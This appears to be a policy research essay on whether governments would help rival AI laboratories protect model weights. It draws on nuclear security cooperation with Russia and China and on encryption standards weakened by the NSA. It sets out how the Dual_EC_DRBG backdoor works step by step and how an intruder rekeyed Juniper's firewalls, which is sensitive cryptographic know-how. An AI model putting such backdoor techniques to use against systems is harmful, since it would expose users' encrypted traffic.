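RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. AI is an obvious reason they might, since it can give a small group skills it would otherwise have to hire. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied how attackers used Anthropic's models, based on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded from the study that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in what it calls orchestration, rather than in technical skill. Orchestration roughly means how well an attacker gets AI to carry out the stages of an operation together.

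In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on cyber operations it had disrupted over the previous six months. Suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and individuals with political motives had all used the company's model, Claude, in these operations. States and non-state groups can thus get help from the same model, although a state may make better use of it.

Both reports cover only people whom Anthropic caught using its own products, so they may miss careful state hackers. A banned account also doesn't show that its owner could have broken into a laboratory secured to SL3. The reports are better evidence that the skills gap is narrowing than that it has closed.

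An OC4 operation has about ninety more people than an OC3 one, and AI might do the work of many of them. It might also help a gang find zero-days. In 2025, Thiergart mentioned a case in which someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in Linux. But AI cannot protect a gang from arrest, give it power over a chip supplier or provide it with officers abroad to recruit employees. Criminals will probably catch up fastest in ordinary hacking, while states keep more of their lead in supply-chain attacks and human spying.

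If criminals acquire some of the abilities of an OC4 attacker, a laboratory will need some of the defences of SL4 just to keep them out. A government that helps its rival against terrorists will then have to shut out more of its own spies, making cooperation less attractive. Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop, which suggests that a few such groups had nearly caught up with states before the latest models appeared. Defenders have AI too, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends using it to write safer code and check systems on a large scale. That might keep criminals out for longer, but it would also hamper spies.

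### Stealing from the state that stole first

Once a government has stolen a model, others could get it without breaking into the developer again, as happened with Khan's copies of the Urenco designs. A terrorist group would need only enough skill to rob the least secure holder, or enough money to bribe someone there.

Suppose criminals have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer, and a 2 per cent chance of stealing it from each government that holds a copy. If three governments hold copies, the chance that criminals get the model from at least one of the four holders is nearly 7 per cent a year. The example uses invented numbers and treats the risks as independent, but it shows how quickly extra copies can undo a developer's precautions. RAND includes less secure copies of sensitive data among the 38 routes of attack it lists.

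A model stolen by an intelligence service could be stolen again, even though the service might guard its copy better than the developer guarded the original. RAND names several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, and in 2017 WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. To benefit from a stolen model, a government would also have to let its military, researchers or companies run it, and thieves could target any of them.

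This weakens the case for helping a rival only as far as SL3. If the United States helped a Chinese laboratory reach only SL3 so that American spies could still get in, spies from any other state capable of an OC4 operation could get in too. RAND considers many of the world's intelligence agencies capable of one, and cites an allegation that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. Russian and North Korean spies might therefore get in, and Washington would have no control over who stole the weights.

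## American nuclear security work with Russia and China

In the 1990s neither the United States nor Russia wanted the other's plutonium, but each had reason to fear the other's spies. An American engineer who installed an alarm in a Russian plutonium storage building would see how much material it held and how the guards protected it. While explaining the alarm, the engineer might reveal how the United States guarded its own plutonium.

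In the nuclear work, both governments feared that the help itself would expose secrets. The argument against cooperation on AI security rests on a different concern, that the helper's own spies would lose access. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence of how rivals cope with the risk of exposure, but weaker evidence of whether a state would help a rival if doing so shut out its own spies.

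### Nunn-Lugar and the buildings Russia kept closed

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving Russia with a huge nuclear stockpile and little money to guard it. That month a new American law, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. This work grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons across the former Soviet Union.

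American weapons laboratories also began working directly with their Russian counterparts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited the Russian institutes in 1992 and later edited a history of the joint work, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, credits the American programmes with helping Russia avoid a "nuclear security nightmare". He helped start the laboratory work, so his assessment is not independent.

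The US Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, paid for fences, cameras, alarms and radiation detectors that would catch someone carrying plutonium out. It also helped Russian sites set up computerised inventories so managers would notice missing material.

Russian secrecy slowed the work. The US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported in 2001 that complete or partial security systems protected 192 of the 603 metric tons of nuclear material at risk of theft. Russian officials' worries about revealing national security information were holding up work on several hundred more tons. Russia was especially unwilling to let Americans into the plants where it assembled and dismantled warheads.

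American officials sometimes accepted a substitute for a visit when Russia refused them entry. Russian staff could photograph the finished work, the Americans could check it remotely, or the Russian side could certify that it had installed what the Americans had paid for. The Americans gave up some certainty about what their money had bought, since a photograph of a camera above a vault door doesn't show whether the guards watch the screen. But they improved security at buildings they could not have reached by insisting on full access.

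The work shrank as relations worsened and Russia grew richer. In 2013 Russia let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse. This ended most of the Pentagon's part in the work, though a narrower arrangement kept some nuclear security projects going. In December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, Russian officials told the Americans they would accept almost no further help.

### Advice on warheads without the American design

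Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, a December 1994 agreement, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together until 2005 on safely dismantling warheads and securing the buildings that held them.

One of their projects was TOBOS, an automated system that tracked the location and condition of every nuclear weapon across a group of Russian facilities. Its sensors connected to the warheads and the rooms around them, so an engineer who knew the system well might learn something about the warheads. The Americans also had secrets to protect, because the obvious way to help was to describe how they monitored their own weapons.

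The Americans protected their own designs partly by limiting their help to telling the Russians what would not work. When a Russian team described an approach that was bound to fail, an American could warn them without saying what American engineers had done instead. If the Russians had eight plausible designs, ruling out one would save them wasted effort but leave seven, while naming the American choice would give away the secret. This method depended on people who already knew each other's work, because the Americans had to understand a Russian idea well enough to see its flaw and to judge how much a warning would reveal.

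### How an information barrier answers one question

A country that promises to destroy warheads may have to prove it. Inspectors could measure the radiation from a warhead and compare it with the radiation from the dismantled parts, because each batch of plutonium has its own characteristics. But a full measurement would also reveal the plutonium's age, mass and composition, and Russian law kept some of those details secret.

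Scientists therefore developed the information barrier, a device that measures the plutonium but tells the inspector only "yes" or "no". They demonstrated one at Los Alamos in 2000. One possible question concerned two forms of plutonium. Bomb makers want plutonium-239 with little plutonium-240, because plutonium-240 is far more prone to the spontaneous fission that can set off a bomb too early. The inspector could ask whether the container held plutonium with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The check would run roughly as follows:

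1. Both governments agree on the question and the threshold of 0.1 in advance.
2. Staff place the closed container in front of a detector, which records the radiation coming through the walls.
3. A computer behind a physical barrier calculates the ratio. If the plutonium has 6 parts of plutonium-240 to 94 of plutonium-239, the result is about 0.064.
4. The computer compares 0.064 with 0.1 and sends "yes" to the inspector's display.
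5. The device holds the measurements only briefly, so the inspector cannot take them home.

The inspector learns only that the ratio lies between 0 and 0.1. If the inspector could also ask about 0.05, then 0.075 and so on, each answer would halve the remaining range. Ten questions would narrow it to a width of about 0.0001, which is nearly as revealing as the measurement itself. The owner therefore has to limit the number of questions, so the two sides set them beforehand.

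A "yes" also doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the same test. Checking the plutonium's mass and age as well would make cheating harder. Each side would still have to trust the machine. The owner would worry that it secretly stored the measurements, and the inspector would worry that someone had rigged it to show "yes". They could reduce the inspector's worry by testing the machine on containers whose contents both sides already knew.

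The scientists who took part thought the method was workable, but no agreement has used it, because relations between the governments prevented it. The demonstration is evidence that rivals can design a check that protects secrets, but no one has tested the method on a government with something to hide.

### What Americans saw at Chinese nuclear sites

China's weapons scientists began seeking out their American counterparts in the late 1970s. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He went as a private citizen. The Chinese let him walk through the test tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which he gave to Los Alamos scientists who wanted to know how well the ground at Lop Nur carried the shock of an explosion. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and Agnew said he told them very little.

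Five Americans visited Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Only two were full weapons scientists, and the other three had links to American intelligence work on foreign weapons. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew this and still gave the group extraordinary access.

Hecker visited the weapons institute at Mianyang in October 1994, hoping to learn how well China guarded its nuclear material. He and his colleagues learned more about the Chinese weapons programme than the United States had ever been told. They did not know that the institute had set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, a step towards the smaller warheads that would later let China put several on one missile.

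The visits therefore gave American intelligence more access to China, though the Chinese decided how much. A government that helps its rival with security may lose some of its secret sources but gain a chance to talk to the people it had been watching. Such contact is more useful for monitoring a programme than for acquiring its technology, because a host can show visitors around a laboratory without letting them copy anything.

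China got less access in return. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, as the Americans had seen Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

### Workshops, a glossary and a model store in Beijing

The American government approved a formal exchange with China's nuclear laboratories in July 1994. Hecker had seen lax or non-existent security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre in Beijing, and worried about the weapons sites too. Many officials in Washington worried more about Chinese spying and about China's links to Pakistan's and North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes.

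American officials kept the exchange with China narrow. A group drawn from six parts of the government, including the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, oversaw it, and officials approved the topics in advance. The laboratories checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, decided which buildings they could enter, and coached American staff on how to handle sensitive questions. Running and supervising the exchange cost only about as much as employing 2.2 people full-time.

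The Americans mostly taught methods that Chinese sites could apply themselves, so they did not need to visit any secret Chinese store or see the resulting plans. In March 1997, Sandia ran a two-week workshop in Beijing on designing physical protection for nuclear stores. A second workshop, in 1998, covered where to place cameras, alarms and measuring instruments. The two sides also wrote a shared glossary of nuclear security terms because they had often struggled to understand each other.

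In June 1998 the Americans and Chinese combined their nuclear security methods in a model storage facility at the China Institute of Atomic Energy and showed it to Chinese officials and industry for a week. The Americans supplied metal detectors, cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system for tracking material. The Chinese supplied the building, the fencing and instruments that measure nuclear material without opening its container. Because the demonstration was at a civilian institute, China could let Americans see every part of the system without admitting them to a weapons site.

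However, the demonstration did not itself secure any of China's working stores. By the end of 1998, the partners were planning to use the methods at a working Chinese fuel plant. Better protection was expensive for China at the time, and nobody outside its weapons complex could check whether the weapons sites had improved theirs.

### The explosion that might have revealed old secrets

China refused one American proposal because of what it might disclose. In 1996 Sandia suggested a joint experiment to help monitor the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions. Monitors listen for shock waves from secret tests and need to tell them apart from tremors caused by mines, factories and earthquakes. The experiment would probably have set off ordinary explosives of a known size near each country's test site.

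Such an explosion would also help analysts reinterpret old recordings. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from a formula such as:

*m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude of the shock, *Y* is the yield in thousands of tons of TNT, and *a* depends on the local rock. If analysts' value of *a* is off by 0.3, their yield estimate will be off by a factor of about 2.5. An explosion of known yield would let them correct *a* and then recalculate the yield of every earlier test at the same site.

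The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which is thought to run China's main test site, declined to take part for this reason. Its caution made sense even though China did not object to better monitoring as such. Cooperation continued, and by 1998 the two sides were planning a different monitoring project at the same institute. The rock that Agnew took home in 1982 could have helped with the same calculation, which suggests that China had become more careful since then, or had not realised at the time how useful the rock could be.

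### Why the United States withheld coded locks

Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that stop anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear warhead. They would make a stolen warhead harder for terrorists to use and a mutinous officer less dangerous, so a state benefits when its rival has them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs during the Cold War as a precedent for keeping competitors safer.

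China asked for the same help. Agnew brought the request back from Lop Nur, but Department of Energy officials told him the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument looks weak, since the treaty's ban on helping to make nuclear weapons is meant to stop them spreading to states that have none, and China had been a nuclear power since 1964.

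In the early 1990s Chinese scientists asked again, this time for help with older PALs, according to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence specialist who often visited China. The Americans again refused, although by then they had more reason to help. Hecker and his colleagues believed that Chinese warheads relied on strict handling rules for their safety, and that an accident or attack that set off the conventional explosive at one point might cause a nuclear explosion.

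American officials worried about revealing how their own warheads worked. A determined thief may be able to bypass a simple lock on the outside of a weapon, so designers built later permissive action links (PALs) deep into the warhead. Such a lock is hard to explain fully without explaining some of the electronics around it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers gain through work and find hard to write down. Engineers can share the idea of a simple lock in a conversation or a published paper, but sharing a complex system takes long, detailed discussions in which somebody may reveal secrets. Scientists who know each other well are better at helping without giving secrets away, as the Americans did when they warned Russian engineers against designs that would fail.

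American and Chinese scientists shared far less experience. Clyde Layne, a senior scientist at Sandia, said that his Chinese counterparts had confused PALs with a different technology. Nancy Prindle, also of Sandia, found that Chinese participants in the exchange were all either over 60 or under 30, because the Cultural Revolution had deprived China of much of a generation of scientists. With so much to explain, the Americans would have found it harder to help without revealing too much.

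Ding's account fits modern PALs better than the old ones China asked for. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in 1969 that a 12-year-old could understand the early mechanism within minutes once someone explained the idea. The United States had probably stopped using such locks by the 1990s, so sharing them would have revealed little of value. Politics is a more likely reason for the American refusal. The Chinese government had violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and few American officials would have wanted to explain to Congress why they were helping China with its warheads.

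The comparison with Russia is also difficult because China had more to learn. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, the United States 1,054 and China about 45. Hecker considered the exchanges with China riskier for the Americans, since a less experienced partner could gain more from a stray remark. In a 1994 paper, his team suggested that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia, in which case the American refusal may have kept very little from Beijing.

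### The Cox Report ends the exchange

The exchange with China ended because of an accusation about warhead designs, a subject the security workshops did not cover. In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including details of the W88, which American submarines carry. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and in October 1998 it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories.

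The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use it in its next missiles. Its classified version appeared in January 1999, and in March the *New York Times* reported that secrets had come from Los Alamos. The government then dismissed a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, and later charged him with 59 offences. Lee spent about nine months in custody, much of it in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him. Hecker doesn't accept the espionage claims but thinks Lee committed "egregious security violations".

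Scholars at Stanford University, led by Michael May, disputed the report the same year. They found that some important facts were wrong and some conclusions unwarranted. In particular, the report gave too little evidence to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from published sources.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads. The panel said this had probably helped China concentrate on the most promising lines of work. But it thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American ones, and it saw no evidence that the theft had yet improved China's deployed missiles. It also warned against ending scientific contacts, because they might make nuclear weapons safer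 and less likely to spread.

Chinese spies may therefore have succeeded without help from the laboratory exchange. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshops, so the workshops cannot have been the source of his documents. Earlier visits could in principle have contributed, but Hecker writes that in nearly thirty years nobody has proved the claims of espionage at Los Alamos. Public evidence cannot rule out a leak that both governments have kept secret.

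The knowledge China gained openly may have mattered more. Hecker believes its scientists were less interested in particular weapons than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer models. China later rebuilt its own weapons institute along similar lines. Visitors can learn how a good laboratory works even when security staff keep them away from classified drawings. American critics therefore had some reason to think the exchanges would strengthen a competitor, even if they were wrong about how.

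### China's terms for starting again

After the Cox Report, China cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories, and American officials and members of Congress discouraged their own scientists from renewing it. By 2004 both sides had reasons to try again. The attacks of September 2001 had made nuclear terrorism a greater worry, and Beijing was preparing to host the 2008 Olympics. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons institute, told Hecker he wanted to resume cooperation.

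General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, set two conditions. A senior American official had to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, could get the Bush administration to agree to the first statement but not the second. The Obama administration did not put the statements in writing either.

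The argument was partly about reputation. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report's claim that their country owed its weapons to spying, and the scientists who had built those weapons felt humiliated. Brooks thought China should focus on the future, but Qian had been personally embarrassed and would not give way.

The partners also wanted different things. Hu said that only about 100 of the institute's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Its leaders were more interested in basic science, where American help would save them money. The Americans mainly wanted to improve security and saw science as a way to build trust. Security cooperation therefore required more from them than cameras and locks, because China wanted help with research that might also support its weapons programme.

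China and the United States found it easier to work together through civilian institutions. In 2005 they held another demonstration in Beijing. Before the Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues and moved thousands of radioactive sources to safer places. A 2011 agreement led to a large nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016.

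The benefit to China's weapons sites is uncertain. Hecker believes that methods from the civilian institutes spread to them and greatly improved their security, but he admits that the Americans lost the direct contact they needed to find out how much the weapons complex adopted. Official cooperation has since faded even on the civilian side, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, blames on strategic competition (NTI 2026). In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries together at the training centre to keep an unofficial conversation going.

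## Encryption standards weakened by an intelligence agency: DES and Dual_EC_DRBG

A government could try to protect its rival from terrorists and keep its own spies' access by offering security with a hidden gap. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness that it believes only it can exploit. Offering a hidden gap would work if such weaknesses were dependable, but the history of two American encryption standards suggests that they are less dependable than they look.

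### DES and the 56-bit key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for an encryption method to protect the American government's unclassified computer data. IBM submitted one that grew out of its work on cash machines for a bank. The Bureau had the NSA evaluate it and in 1977 issued it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

A DES key is 56 binary digits (bits) long, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. An attacker with no better method can try keys until one turns the scrambled message into readable text. This is called a brute-force search, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

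Two American cryptographers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, thought 56 bits were too few. In October 1975 Hellman wrote to the Bureau that DES was "probably secure against commercial assault" but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence organisation. He outlined a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys per second, and put its cost at $20 million. Smid and Branstad, in *The Data Encryption Standard*, a history by two of the Bureau's own staff, quote the pair's argument that 8 more bits would outstrip even intelligence agencies' budgets, while 8 fewer would let almost any reasonably sized organisation break the cipher. Hellman's machine would try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. If its cost rises in line with the number of keys, the same speed would cost roughly this much at other lengths:

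| Key length | Possible keys | Cost of a machine that tries them all in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | $78,000 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | $20 million |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $5.1 billion |

Other experts expected a much slower search. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million would take two to ten years to build and then six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day.

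The NSA convinced IBM that a shorter DES key was enough, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which doesn't give the original length. The committee found no tampering with the design, and said IBM had agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. Users and sellers at the workshops thought the key would serve for 10 to 15 years, although a longer one would have cost little more. Some also worried that changing its length would make products impossible to export.

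Whatever the NSA intended, the key length made DES too hard for criminals to break, but perhaps not for a rich government. A government would achieve something similar by helping a rival's AI laboratory reach SL3 and no further. The NSA has not said whether it built a machine like Hellman's, but any other government that could obtain a million suitable chips could also have built one and exploited the same weakness.

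The gap also closed as chips improved. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. It was slower than Hellman's design but cost about an eightieth as much, so an organised criminal group could have afforded one.

Some users kept DES after its protection failed. In his foreword to the Foundation's book on the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using it because they had invested so much in equipment for it. Much of that equipment was American. By the late 1980s, the main American interbank payment system used DES to protect messages worth $1.5 trillion a week from tampering. If the NSA did want a cipher it could break, that cipher was also protecting American banks.

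### The attack that IBM kept quiet about

Critics also suspected, wrongly, that whoever chose the numbers in DES's S-boxes had hidden a shortcut there for breaking the cipher. The S-boxes are eight fixed tables that DES uses in each of the 16 rounds of scrambling it applies to a message. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers, and at the NSA's request it kept quiet about some of what the agency had learned in testing.

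The secret was a defence against differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack that outside researchers published only around 1990. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that he and the rest of IBM's design team had known of it since 1974. The attacker has the target's machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine uses the same key for both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to an S-box. If a given input difference often produces the same output difference, the attacker can follow it through the rounds and work back to the key.

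IBM chose its tables to make this difficult. For any difference going into an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same difference coming out, so the attacker's guess is right at most a quarter of the time. The chances roughly multiply across S-boxes, so a guess that has to hold at ten of them succeeds less than once in a million attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack in public, estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, or more than 1,000 terabytes of text. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir had no part in the design, and their estimate supports him.

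The Senate committee found that the NSA had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, so the agency had some part in strengthening the cipher against a subtle attack as well as in shortening its key. According to Coppersmith, IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed the attack and ended the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. Users benefited from this knowledge without learning it, as Russian engineers later did when Americans warned them against designs that would fail. But a foreign government that read the standard in 1977 could not tell whether the unexplained numbers had been chosen to strengthen the cipher or to weaken it.

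### How two points on a curve open a backdoor

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator that became an American standard in 2006. Encryption software makes keys from random numbers, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. Computers can collect only a little true randomness, for instance from small irregularities in their hardware. A generator stretches that randomness into a long series of numbers by keeping a secret internal number, called the state, which it updates each time it produces a number.

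Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, where a rule defines how to add any two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it together. A computer can do this quickly even for enormous multipliers, but nobody has published a practical way to find the multiplier from the result.

The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. Some number *d* links them, so that *P = dQ*. Anyone can look up the points, but only someone who created them together is likely to know *d*. That person can predict the generator as follows:

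1. The generator multiplies *Q* by its current state, *s*, and takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point. It drops the first 16 bits and puts out the other 240 as random.
2. It also multiplies *P* by *s*. The horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next state.
3. An eavesdropper sees the 240 bits, because internet protocols send some random numbers openly before they create secret keys. The eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and one of them gives back the point *sQ*.
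4. The eavesdropper multiplies this point by *d*. Since *d × sQ = s × dQ = sP*, the result contains the next state.
5. The eavesdropper runs the generator forward from there and obtains every later number, including the keys.

The same steps work with ordinary numbers. Let *Q* be 2 and *d* be 3, so *P* is 6. If the state is 5, the output is 10 and the next state is 30. Someone who knows *d* and sees the 10 can multiply 10 by 3 to get the next state. With ordinary numbers, anyone could also divide 10 by 2 to find the 5, but nobody can do that division on the curve.

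Anyone who knows *d* can attack Dual EC with little computing power, whereas attacking DES favoured whoever had the most money. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) report tests that they and other researchers ran on several software products. The real *d* is not public, so the team replaced the standard points with a pair whose relation it knew. Using 16 processors, it recovered the state of one RSA Security product in less than three seconds. Microsoft's took up to about three hours in the most difficult case. This looks almost ideal as a NOBUS weakness, since a rival without *d* gains nothing from a bigger computer.

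### From the NSA to an international standard

Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in early 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output was not properly random. Outputting far fewer bits at each step would have stopped his attack and, as it later turned out, closed the backdoor. That June, NIST standardised Dual EC unchanged as one of four random number generators.

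John Kelsey, a NIST employee, had asked in October 2004 where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, a colleague outside NIST, told him that it was essentially the public key for a random private key. Johnson added that *Q* could also be generated another way, which would have made a backdoor much less likely. He said the NSA had vetoed that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

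Other countries' standards bodies did not stop Dual EC either. By 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft standard for random number generation that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. In 2005 ISO issued a standard with Dual EC in it.

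In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference that whoever created the generator's two points could have kept a way to predict its output. They did not claim that anyone had. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) advised people never to use the generator. NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the standard.

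The rules of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard gave users little protection. An appendix explained how to generate new points but recommended against it, and products that used other points could not get the certification that many government customers required.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported on secret NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and they called the effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its products, which helps explain why anyone used such a poor generator.

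Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. This is hard to square with the reported payment to RSA Security. The website Project Bullrun leaves open whether the NSA built Dual EC with a backdoor, since the mathematics proves only that it could have, but the leaked documents make it likely that it did.

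### How an intruder took over Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American company, sells firewalls that also encrypt traffic between offices. In 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, using its own point *Q* instead of the NSA's. It later said this was safe because ScreenOS fed Dual EC's output into another generator before using it.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that the other generator never ran. The program used one counter for two purposes, and the counter always reached its limit before the other generator's turn. The devices therefore sent out raw numbers from Dual EC. The same 2008 release also increased the length of a random value that each device sends openly. The value went from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough for an attacker, who needs about 26. The researchers bought a Juniper device,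 installed a point whose secret they knew, and decrypted its connections using only recorded traffic.

In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another, which allowed anyone who knew the *d* for the new point to read the traffic. The random numbers looked the same as before, so examining them would not have revealed the change. In 2013 Juniper assured customers that it used its own point, unaware that it had been replaced. It distributed the altered version to customers, including parts of the US government, until it discovered the change in December 2015.

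Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders were APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper employees also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had made some contracts conditional on the use of Dual EC. The Defense Department declined to discuss this. If both accounts are right, an American agency pressed a company to install a weakness that a Chinese group then used against the company's customers.

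The mathematics behind NOBUS was not broken in this case. There is no public sign that anyone ever calculated the *d* for the NSA's points, and the intruder did not need it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who worked on the Juniper study, calls what the intruder did "rekeying" the backdoor, in comments that Muffett reposts in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*. By Green's account, the intruder had to change only 32 bytes. Adding a backdoor to a product that had none would have taken much larger changes, which Juniper's engineers would have been more likely to spot.

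The case doesn't prove that every NOBUS weakness fails. Where nobody replaced the points, the NSA may have had years of access that no rival shared, and how much it learned is secret. It is unclear whether the NSA or anyone else knew the *d* for Juniper's original point. But an agency that judges a backdoor safe because *d* is secret overlooks anyone who can edit the software and replace the point.

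### The open competition for AES

By the late 1990s DES was too weak, and NIST chose its successor more openly. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST published the fifteen designs that qualified, held open conferences and let cryptographers, including rival entrants, look for flaws. In 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it a standard the following year.

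A Russian or Chinese official had several reasons to trust AES without trusting NIST. The designers worked for neither the NSA nor an American company, and they explained how they had derived the S-box from published mathematics. The shortest AES key has 128 bits. A machine as fast as Hellman's would need about ten billion billion years to try every possible key, so even an agency with a much larger budget could not break the cipher this way. Experts from many countries tried to break it and failed, although success would have made their reputations.

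The open process that selected AES could not rule out an attack known only to an intelligence agency. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before the public did, so a careful foreign government might still have hesitated to adopt AES in 2001. That doubt has weakened as AES has survived about 25 more years of public study. The US government also approved AES for classified information in 2003, which would have been reckless if the NSA knew of a flaw that others might find. The agency would have had less reason to worry about a NOBUS ("nobody but us") flaw, which it believed only it could exploit.

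AES shows that a state will sometimes give up its own access for the sake of security. The American government standardized a cipher that its own spies, as far as anyone knows, cannot break, because American banks and agencies needed one too. But the NSA could still spy on people who used AES, by breaking into their computers before they encrypted anything or by targeting the random numbers from which they made their keys. Anyone who knows *d* can work out an AES key generated with Dual EC, and the NSA was promoting Dual EC within a few years of the decision on AES.

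### What a shared AI security standard could borrow

Intelligence agencies would probably help write any serious American standard for protecting model weights, since they know the most about what other states' spies can do. A Chinese laboratory would then have reason to ask whether their advice contained a deliberate weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG.

Much of the security advice could not hide a backdoor. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights contains no secret number, and neither does a limit on outgoing data. A laboratory can build the limit itself and measure what gets through. Random number generators, encryption chips and the keys used to verify software updates are more dangerous because they depend on secrets or on code that few people can check. For these, a shared standard could use openly tested methods like AES and have each side create its own secret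 values and write its own code. The standard would also have to allow certification of products that did so, which NIST's rules for Dual EC did not.

Agencies could also try to recommend protection that they could still beat, as the NSA may have done with the length of the DES key. For example, they might suggest limiting transfers to 100 kilobytes per second, which would probably stop criminals but not a patient state. A rival can calculate how long a theft would take as easily as Hellman estimated the cost of his machine, and then tighten the limit or knowingly accept it as protection against criminals. A visible weakness like this may be the most an agency can keep without deceiving the rival it is helping.

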